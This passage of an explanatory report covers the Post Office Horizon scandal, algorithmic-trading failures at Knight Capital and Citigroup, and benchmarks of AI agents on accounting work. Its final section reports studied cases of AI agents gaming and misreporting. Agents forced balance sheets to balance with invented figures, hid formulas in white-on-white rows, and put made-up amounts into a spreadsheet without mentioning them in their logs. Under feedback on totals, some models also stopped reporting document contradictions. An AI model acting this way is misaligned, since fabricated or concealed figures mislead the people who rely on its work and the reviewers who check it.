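EY, the Post Office's outside auditor, had noticed part of the problem by 2011, when it recommended tighter control over Fujitsu's access to the system and over changes to it. The Financial Reporting Council, the British regulator of auditors, opened an investigation into EY's audits of the Post Office in 2025. EY's warning makes the case harder to judge, because it suggests that the auditors understood the risk of unauthorised changes. But an audit of the whole company can miss errors that ruin individual branches, since £24,000 is tiny in the Post Office's accounts.

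Williams has so far published only the first volume of his final report, on the human impact and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) explained that the rest would not appear before September 2026, because the people and organisations facing criticism had to have a chance to respond. Headlines collected by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* up to 1 December 2026 include no later volume, but they include a police announcement that the criminal investigation is focusing on 15 suspects. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges, so who personally knew what is still partly unresolved.

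### The presumption that computers work

English rules on computer evidence made it easier for the Post Office to win these cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

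Presuming that a simple device worked is fairly sensible, because prosecutors would waste a great deal of time if they had to prove it for every clock and till. A defendant can also challenge a clock by comparing it with another clock. But a sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence that only Fujitsu and the Post Office had, so the presumption was very hard to challenge in practice, even though the law allowed it.

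In 2007 the Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had called the helpline repeatedly, but he couldn't show what was wrong with Horizon, and the judge concluded that the system had been working properly. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt. As with Birmingham's completion certificates, his signature on the branch's accounts became evidence against him, although he had signed because the branch could not go on trading otherwise.

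A system can be right nearly all the time and still be responsible for many of the cases that reach a court, so general reliability is a poor defence of the presumption. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their books 12 times a year, and Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000 of these accounts. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If staff at another 12 branches steal similar amounts, the software causes half of all large shortfalls, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of such errors. A court needs to know how common software errors are compared with theft, which can't be worked out from the system's reliability alone.

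In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a compromise to the Ministry of Justice. Anyone relying on computer evidence would have to disclose the system's known faults and the records of how its owner managed them. If the disclosure raised real doubts, they would also have to prove that the evidence was reliable. This would be much easier than proving that every computer works, and in Misra's trial it would have required the Post Office to disclose the fault that it and Fujitsu had just been discussing.

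In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases, and it took responses until April. The presumption was still in force then. Any reform would have to define which software it covers, which is difficult because almost all evidence now passes through a computer. A disclosure rule would also work only if the software's owner kept an honest list of faults, and it could discourage companies from looking for faults.

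### How far this evidence goes

Records like these are good at showing how a failure happened. Furman could establish that three people at Citibank shared the same belief about a field on a screen because he had the manual, the emails and their testimony. A survey of companies would not have revealed this. Such details also help in choosing a remedy, since the disclosure rule that might have saved Misra would not have helped Citibank.

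Inquiries and court records provide very little evidence of how often such failures happen. Courts and inquiries investigate disasters, such as these three or the trading losses at Knight Capital in 2012, and hardly ever systems that worked. For every payment like the one to Revlon's lenders, there may be thousands of errors that a second or third reviewer caught, and nobody has reason to publish those. Grant Thornton made the same point in its remark about other councils. To estimate the risk of a new finance system, a researcher would have to count the failures among all the councils that installed one in a given period.

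Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture. By November 2026, three convictions linked to Capture had gone to the appeal court. These cases are about three decades old but received serious attention only after Horizon had become a national scandal, which suggests that the number of known failures depends heavily on where people have looked.

Investigators also cannot examine every failure in such detail. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) held 226 days of hearings, heard evidence in person from 298 witnesses and gave the participants more than two million pages of documents. No one will hold an inquiry of that size into an ordinary accounting error. Even in large inquiries, witnesses have reasons to protect themselves, and some documents, such as the report on Birmingham's suppliers, stay confidential.

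Inquiries and court records probably also make concealment look more common than lost knowledge. People who hide a fault may leave emails that lawyers know how to look for, but slowly forgetting how to calculate a tax adjustment leaves no such trace and usually doesn't do enough damage for anyone to sue. Researchers found the Finnish firm's case only by chance.

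## Incident records and field research on algorithmic trading

Trading firms usually discover their mistakes sooner than accounting firms do, because a wrong order can start losing money within seconds. Regulators have published detailed accounts of some of the worst trading failures. In several of them, staff were watching the software as it failed and had strong reasons to stop it.

### From a decision to automated orders

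Suppose a trader at a bank decides to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader enters the whole basket in an order management system, which checks it against the bank's limits. The system refuses any order that exceeds a "hard block", but if an order exceeds only a "soft block", it shows a warning that the trader can override. The trader also chooses an algorithm, for instance one that spreads the sale over the day in line with the usual trading volume. The algorithm divides each large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, and a router sends these to the exchanges.

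A person can therefore intervene when entering the order, when answering the warnings, or later, by watching the trades and cancelling the rest of the order. Many firms also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. But nobody approves the child orders one by one. At some firms nobody approves the parent orders either, because they arrive electronically from other brokers.

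### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August that year, its order router, SMARS, ran out of control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes back nine years.

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. To know when to stop, Power Peg counted the shares it had traded. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it sent out child orders until the count reached 1,000. The failure then developed in these steps:

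1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes/no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
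4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody did.
5. From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived.
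6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. These led to over 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

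### Why watching the screen didn't help

At the market open, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

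The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so new orders carrying the flag now activated it there too.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults. To see why it was dangerous here, the team needed to know that Power Peg was still on the servers, that it no longer stopped automatically, and that the flag now had a second meaning. The emails named the right function, but Knight had not used it for nine years. The case resembles Naur's account of programs whose theory has been lost, although the SEC did not establish whether the people who built Power Peg were still at the firm.

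Staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without understanding Power Peg, but Knight had no procedure telling them when to do that. Knight also lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

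Knight had missed a chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could also send wrong orders. Staff who reviewed the firm's controls that year mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

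Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so they are the regulator's version of events. The SEC concluded with hindsight that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the disaster. But that conclusion is hard to dispute, since a second technician would only have had to notice that one of the eight servers had the wrong files.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

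On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm made a typing error that created an order thousands of times too large. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm, and their *Final Notices* (both 2024) give the same main figures.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares by trading an index. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

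The trader did check the value, in a field that was supposed to multiply the number of units by the latest index price. The price feed wasn't working, so the program used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting 58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them. Comparing two numbers is useful only if they come from different sources, and here the software had produced the displayed value by changing the sign of the number of units.

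Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 concerned hard blocks. The trader overrode all the others with one click. A soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million had also been triggered, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and said only that the value could not be found.

A last box then asked the trader to confirm the remaining orders and gave their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", which makes it less certain that displaying the amount would have prevented Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders. A person who has learned to click through warnings may also click through a useful one. After an earlier incident in 2020, a trader at the firm had said that the warning box appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

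Most of the basket never reached the market:

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

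The firm had two teams that were supposed to notice this kind of error. The desk that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and the people covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the orders traded, the covering staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the basket. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

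The trader found the error without help, about 14 minutes after sending the orders. While checking that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade correctly, the trader expected to see a net long position of about $1.075 billion in shares, but the screen showed a net short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader recognised the mistake because they knew what the figure should have been. The 284 alerts were about individual orders and did not include that expected figure.

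A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all the orders without relying on anyone's attention. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the incident.

### What Citigroup already knew

Citigroup's own auditors had found many of the weaknesses. In August 2020 they warned that in Europe nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. That November they tested 31 controls in the business where the 2022 error occurred and judged only 61% of them effective. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also raised concerns repeatedly since 2018.

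In another part of the firm, traders changed a limit in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless, but nobody could have known that at the time.

A control can also be disabled by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in its router that duplicated checks elsewhere. Because of a bug, this also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. In May a client's order in a single stock set off child orders at a rate of about 600 a second. Citigroup had generated 1,066,493 of them by the time it stopped the order, or about half an hour's worth at that rate. Bainbridge had pointed out decades earlier that somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, but Citigroup's monitoring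 staff relied on the disabled control to warn them and missed the problem.

The auditors knew about the unmonitored overrides and had told managers, who were working through a long list of repairs, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of what went wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) acknowledges that the firm fixed a significant majority of the problems its own reviewers had raised during the four years it investigated. But the firm did not fix enough of them in time. The fines came to about £62 million after discounts for settling early. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

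### Two Sigma's unprotected models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, also left a known weakness in place, though the result was less visible. In January 2025 the SEC penalised the firm over the computer models it used to choose investments. Employees knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the models' settings, but the firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to models that were trading clients' money. The changes made some client funds perform better than they otherwise would have and others worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds that lost out and paid $90 million in penalties.

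A limit on order size would not have helped here, because no order was thousands of times too large and the models kept making plausible trades. Even a good model loses money in some months, so a poor result was not clear evidence of interference. A record of every change, reviewed by someone other than the person who made the change, would have been much more useful. But the main failure was that people at the firm knew the models were open to tampering, and for more than four years nobody made sure they were secured.

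### Inevitable or preventable?

Each of these failures looks easy to prevent in hindsight, but the next one may have a different cause. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether good organisation can prevent such accidents in general. Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and coupling is tight when each step sets off the next so directly that people have little time to intervene. He also thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity.

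Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations" disagreed, pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people had used dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Staff in these organisations look for small failures, report them, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, applied both ideas to trading firms. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions. They also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that uses machine learning to derive its trading strategies from data. They concluded that automated markets have both of the features Perrow described, but that careful firms can still reduce the danger.

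Their main evidence for Perrow's side is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost $1 trillion in less than half an hour. A mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. Other firms' algorithms treated the selling as a sign that prices would fall further, so they sold as well. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data arrived late. Many firms' software detected that their data sources disagreed and stopped trading, which was prudent for each firm but left fewer buyers in a falling market. US regulators did not think these pauses were a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers considered them more important.

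By contrast, Tyler Capital stopped trading in February 2017 because staff could no longer watch its software closely, even though the trades were going normally. A ship's anchor had cut both of the undersea cables Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in Chicago, but the software was next to the exchange and kept running. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired a law firm to help it simulate a disaster and the resulting legal case. Staff had to relax some of the controls to make the disaster possible.

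This is encouraging, but it comes from one firm that saw itself as a leader in managing risk and chose to be named. Min and Borch checked what people told them against internal documents, and they believe Tyler Capital had gone further than most of its competitors. Even so, the firm took almost 30 minutes to use its kill switch. At the average rate of Knight's losses, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million. Min and Borch expect staff would have reacted much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but they think firms need automatic controls to back up their staff.

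Perrow's theory seems to fit the market as a whole better than it fits Knight. The attempted repair that spread the fault is a good example of a complex interaction, but the accident started with an ordinary slip that a colleague could have caught. With so many firms trading automatically, some are almost certain to have serious accidents, but that doesn't make an accident inevitable at any particular firm.

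Machine learning may make such accidents harder to diagnose. From 213 interviews, Borch found that firms using some forms of it lacked insight into how and why their systems produced trading rules. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) introduces his later book, which describes systems that are opaque even to their designers. At Knight, a programmer with enough time could have read the code and found the missing stopping rule. In a machine-learning system, the fault may not be visible in the code, so firms have to rely more on limits that apply whatever the reason for a trade.

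### What the rules require

The main American rule is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must keep a written description of the controls, check at least once a year that they work, and have their chief executives certify that the controls comply with the rule.

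Knight failed more than a year after the rule first took effect. Its chief executive had signed the certificate in March 2012 without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it did comply. This was the SEC's first case under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with what the failure had cost. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

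In the European Union, the equivalent requirements come from the MiFID II law, which took effect in 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Firms must set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor their systems, and plan for failures. Detailed standards called RTS 6 also require a kill switch. But firms decide what counts as a "suitable" control or an "appropriate" limit, and Min and Borch point out that a firm could comply on paper without making the market much safer. Citigroup had hard blocks in 2022, but it had set the one for a single stock at $2 billion. It cut that limit to $250 million three days after the error.

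National regulators have also differed in how they supervise these firms. To make supervision more consistent, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance in February 2026 on limits, testing, management and the use of outside suppliers. The guidance is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading with human involvement still counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of the order other than where to send it. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone click a button before each trade.

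### What British firms still lacked in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Many could stop an order inside their own systems if it broke a limit. They also introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff watched closely.

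The weaknesses were mostly in what people knew and who was responsible. At some firms, compliance staff didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some also had a weak understanding of the controls. Some firms had not clearly decided who was responsible for a particular control. Others had out-of-date policies or tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithms.

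These gaps matter because somebody has to keep the limits up to date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022, when a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders. A compliance officer who didn't understand the control would have had little reason to ask why the threshold was still 15%.

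The FCA relied mainly on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, and met some of the firms to discuss specific points. Sending a deliberately wrong order through a copy of each firm's systems and seeing where it stops would provide stronger evidence. Knight's own reviewers had also relied on discussions and a list of controls when they concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

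### Why trading errors surface sooner than office errors

People can supervise some fast automated systems. Citigroup's trader found a $444 billion mistake in 14 minutes, while the Finnish accountants' missing adjustment went unnoticed for months and sub-postmasters spent years trying to prove that Horizon made errors. Shares have a public price, and trading firms update their positions all day, so a large error soon shows up as a loss or an unexpected holding. A missing depreciation entry has no immediate effect on the bank balance.

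Hard limits also work when nobody understands the problem. Citigroup's automated controls blocked or suspended orders worth $418 billion, about 94% of the basket, even though the trader had overridden every warning they could. The algorithm also helped by spreading the sale over the day. If it had tried to sell everything at once, stopping it after 14 minutes might have been far too late.

But firms get this quick feedback only on their trades, and a faulty control can go unnoticed for months or years. Knight disabled Power Peg's stopping rule seven years before anyone found out. Citigroup's control on duplicate orders was off for about four months, and the firm did not review its 15% threshold for over two years. None of these faults cost anything until the firm needed the control. To find them sooner, a firm has to test its controls on purpose, and the tests have to follow an order through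 every system it passes through, rather than check each system separately as Citigroup did.

Limits also catch only large errors. In London, Citigroup now blocks any basket worth more than $4 billion. If a trader means to sell $58 million of shares and types $580 million, that block will let the order through, and the trader may see only a warning. A company can use the same kind of limit for payments to suppliers, where an absurdly large amount is easy to define, but the limit won't catch a missing tax adjustment.

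## Tests of AI agents on clerical and financial work

Some companies want AI agents to do the kind of work in which the Finnish accountants missed a tax adjustment. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, by three SAP employees (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026), lists 200 agents for large organisations, about 70 of them in finance. One manages depreciation runs and the related period-end entries. Another calculates accruals, which are costs a company records before the bill arrives. Others reconcile supplier statements with the company's records, pay suppliers, or look for the cause of payroll errors.

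The catalogue is a research summary of possible uses, not a list of systems in operation. It also includes agents that would do some of the checking, such as reviewing ledger balances or looking for duplicate invoices. One HR agent can approve or decline requests on its own if they have waited too long. That would clear a manager's queue, but it would also remove a control if a second person was supposed to approve the request. Dhanyamraju and colleagues recommend that agents wait for an authorised person before doing anything consequential.

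Several entries mention impressive results, such as automatically matching over 95% of incoming payments to invoices, but give no measurement method. In the researchers' own simulation, software had to pick the right agents for a job and combine their answers. It produced 74–98% of the expected content with fewer than ten agents to choose from, but only 32–82% with 200. The jobs also differed, so the larger number of agents may not be the only reason for the drop.

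### Correct entries and wrong totals

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do basic bookkeeping. Its 710 cases, published that June, each contain invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from an invented company. The model has to write the journal entries, which record each transaction in the accounts it affects, and name the documents that support each entry. It then has to produce a balance sheet, a statement of what the company owns and owes. In 230 of the cases the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

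GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of the 480 cases without contradictions. The other models tested were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek Chat and Qwen 3 235B. Some of these are small, cheap models, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the scores probably understate what the best models could do at the time. Scores were much lower on harder cases. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved about nine in ten of the easiest cases and almost none of the hardest, which combine topics such as foreign currency, leases and the tax effects of depreciation.

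Most of the models were better at writing entries than at adding them up. Suppose a company starts with $1,000 in cash, and a model correctly records a receipt of $300 and a payment of $100. The balance should be $1,200, but the model might write $1,300 on the balance sheet. Tumpati and colleagues measured this difference by running each model's entries through a conventional ledger program. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the right balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the balance sheet it wrote itself was right in only 7%. The gap was between 26 and 31 percentage points for Gemini, Qwen and Claude.

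A company can mostly avoid this problem by having the agent write the entries and the accounting software calculate the totals, but this doesn't help if entries are missing. Grok's totals were fairly consistent with its entries, even though it wrote only 40% of the entries it should have.

The wrong citations are harder to fix. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries it had posted to the right accounts with the right amounts. An auditor who traced one of these entries could end up at somebody else's invoice, and the record would look complete until the auditor opened that invoice. A citation counted as wrong if it included even one extra document, so an auditor could still have used some of the citations marked wrong.

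Instructing Gemini more firmly to cite the right documents reduced the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing all the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26 points, but in a real office someone would first have to identify them.

### Feedback from a fixed ledger

The researchers also tried using the ledger program to help the models correct themselves. If a model's balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, the program reported the difference for each section (for example, current assets were $2,800 too low) but didn't reveal the right answer. The model then had one chance to revise its work.

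This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models they tested, which is a large gain from a simple check. But the models also became worse at identifying contradictions between documents:

| Model | Change in contradictions correctly identified | Approximate number of cases, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points | 3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 |
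| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 |

The drop for Gemini could easily be due to chance, and the one for Qwen is only about four cases. Claude's is too large to dismiss. Tumpati and colleagues think this happened because a message about the totals prompted a model that had overlooked a contradiction to make the totals agree, when it should have gone back to the documents. People who have to close the books can do the same, as the sub-postmasters did when they declared cash that wasn't there.

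A check can reduce one kind of error while making another harder to find. It may work better to look for contradictions in a separate step, before the model sees any message about its totals.

Finance professionals reviewed a sample of the cases, and a certified accountant reviewed 143 and rejected none. The cases are still tidier than real accounts, which have missing pages, handwriting and inconsistently spelled supplier names. But the models also couldn't telephone a supplier, as the clerk in Suchman's study was about to do, so it isn't obvious whether agents would do better or worse in a real office.

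### Month-end work with newer models

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models in July on 160 tasks from ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciling accounts, posting transactions, calculating accruals and explaining why costs differed from the budget. The agents could use accounting software, email and spreadsheets. Experts wrote roughly 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

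Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. Fable did better on reconciliation (59.4%) than on accruals and supporting schedules (51.0%), which include work like tracking two depreciation plans.

Each model attempted every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% (about four tasks) fully right all eight times. Work that meets 13 of 14 criteria may still save an accountant time, but the accountant has to find the unmet criterion, which may be different the next month.

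*SaaS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in May with ordinary business software. Agents passed between 23% and 44% of the checkpoints but completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. On a task involving an HR claim, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of the 20 points. It got a date wrong and finished without detecting the error.

Agents' main source of failure may be shifting from handling files to reasoning. In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) found that an agent had more trouble finding files and putting its results in the right place than doing the mathematics. More specific instructions helped. Benchek and colleagues attributed 59–79% of the failures they examined in the three best models to faulty reasoning, and about a quarter to errors in gathering information or following instructions. The two studies used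 different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the shift is real, clearer instructions will help less than they used to.

There is less research on management. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year, hiring staff and choosing clients. Some clients were traps, and failing to recognise them caused 47% of the bankruptcies. The best predictor of success was how much a model used its notes, which were its only record of earlier events once these no longer fitted in its memory.

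### Balance sheets that balance with invented numbers

A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus the owners' share, so a balance sheet whose two sides differ contains an error. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) found that agents often made the two sides match by entering implausible, made-up values. Suppose the assets come to $500 million and the other side to $480 million. An agent that adds $20 million of "other liabilities" makes the sides match, but it also removes the reviewer's only sign that $20 million was unaccounted for.

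The researchers had asked agents and human experts to build financial models, which are large spreadsheets that forecast a company's results or estimate its value. Experts then graded ten tasks:

| Who built it | Average score | Average time | Graders would rebuild from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 1.0 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.7 hours | 6 of 10 |

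GPT-5.4 did fairly well, beating the human expert on three of the ten tasks and taking about a twentieth of the time overall. The experts also made some weak judgements, such as forecasting from short averages when the figures showed a clear trend, but their formulas were properly linked, so a reviewer could trace them and find the weaknesses. The agents often pasted in fixed numbers where there should have been formulas. One imitated a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows of white text on a white background, which would have looked blank to someone viewing the sheet.

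An earlier comparison, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025), tested 48 human workers and four agent systems on 16 office tasks. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents took 88% less time than the human workers, and the two OpenHands agents cost at least 90% less, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent also invented source data. When it couldn't read some scanned bills, it put made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet.

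The log would not have helped much in finding the made-up figures. The agent did not mention them in its written reasoning, and a summary of its steps could list data extraction from receipts when the program it had written contained made-up figures. To find them, someone had to read the program or compare the spreadsheet with the bills. A manager who sees a detailed log may reasonably assume that it describes what the agent did, so a misleading log is worse than an obviously incomplete one.

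Wang and colleagues also found that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, while people mostly worked in visible applications such as Excel. A person who fills in a spreadsheet by hand sees each figure and can notice an odd one, but a program produces the figures all at once, and someone has to check them afterwards. This may be one reason people who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than those who worked without it, though those people may also have been less skilled. People who used AI only for particular steps were 24.3% faster.

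These agents are more than a year old, and newer ones probably read scanned documents better and succeed more often. The more important problem is that agents may still produce a plausible result when they can't do the work, as the invented balancing figures suggest some did in April 2026.

### The errors that remain in the strongest agents

Two versions of the test *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), published in May and revised in August, show how spreadsheet errors change with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the agent. The best score fell from 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks to 72.6 on tasks that recent graduates could not do without help from an experienced colleague. In one spreadsheet, a Claude agent added up the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer was still right. Anyone who checked only the answer would have approved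 a formula that could give a wrong answer when the figures changed.

The second version, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (2026), by Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, appeared in October. It has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, an agent has to get every answer right and meet nearly all of the other requirements for a professional spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex program, had the highest pass rate, 16%.

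That figure sounds worse than it is, because the requirements include details such as aligning numbers to the right. Judged on its answers alone, the best agent was fully correct on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the hardest. Poeltl and colleagues don't report how human professionals would have done on the same tasks, and the experts in *FrontierFinance* were far from perfect.

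They also classified the causes of the wrong answers:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions | 44% | Paid a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lacked professional judgement | 28% | Left an agreed credit line unused and repaid debt only from cash |
| Failed to deliver a working file | 15% | Left the answer cells blank |
| Built the calculation wrongly | 11% | Included 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
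| Didn't notice an absurd result | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product pass 100% |

The 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models got fewer tasks wrong than the eight weaker agents, and their mix of errors was different. Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of the stronger agents' wrong attempts and 52% of the weaker agents'. Building or delivering the spreadsheet badly accounted for 13% of the stronger agents' wrong attempts and 47% of the weaker agents'. According to Poeltl and colleagues, the stronger agents made far fewer errors of construction and delivery, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgement.

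### Why an unskilled reviewer misses them

A misreading is harder to notice than a blank answer cell or an error message, because the spreadsheet usually still works. Suppose an agent calculates the tax deduction for the Finnish company's 10,000-euro machine and takes 25% of the purchase price each year instead of 25% of the remaining value. Both methods give 2,500 euros in the first year, but in the second year the agent's sheet still shows 2,500, when the limit is 1,875. The formula contains no arithmetic mistake, the totals add up, and a reviewer who recalculates 25% of 10,000 gets the same number. To notice the error, the reviewer has to know that the 25% applies to the remaining value.

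A careful reviewer with little training might still catch some misreadings by comparing the result with the instructions. In one task, seven agents reported an account's balance, 933.6 million, instead of the amount of cash that had moved, 26.4 million. But a reviewer who doesn't know the difference between a balance and a movement could accept the wrong figure even after rereading the question many times.

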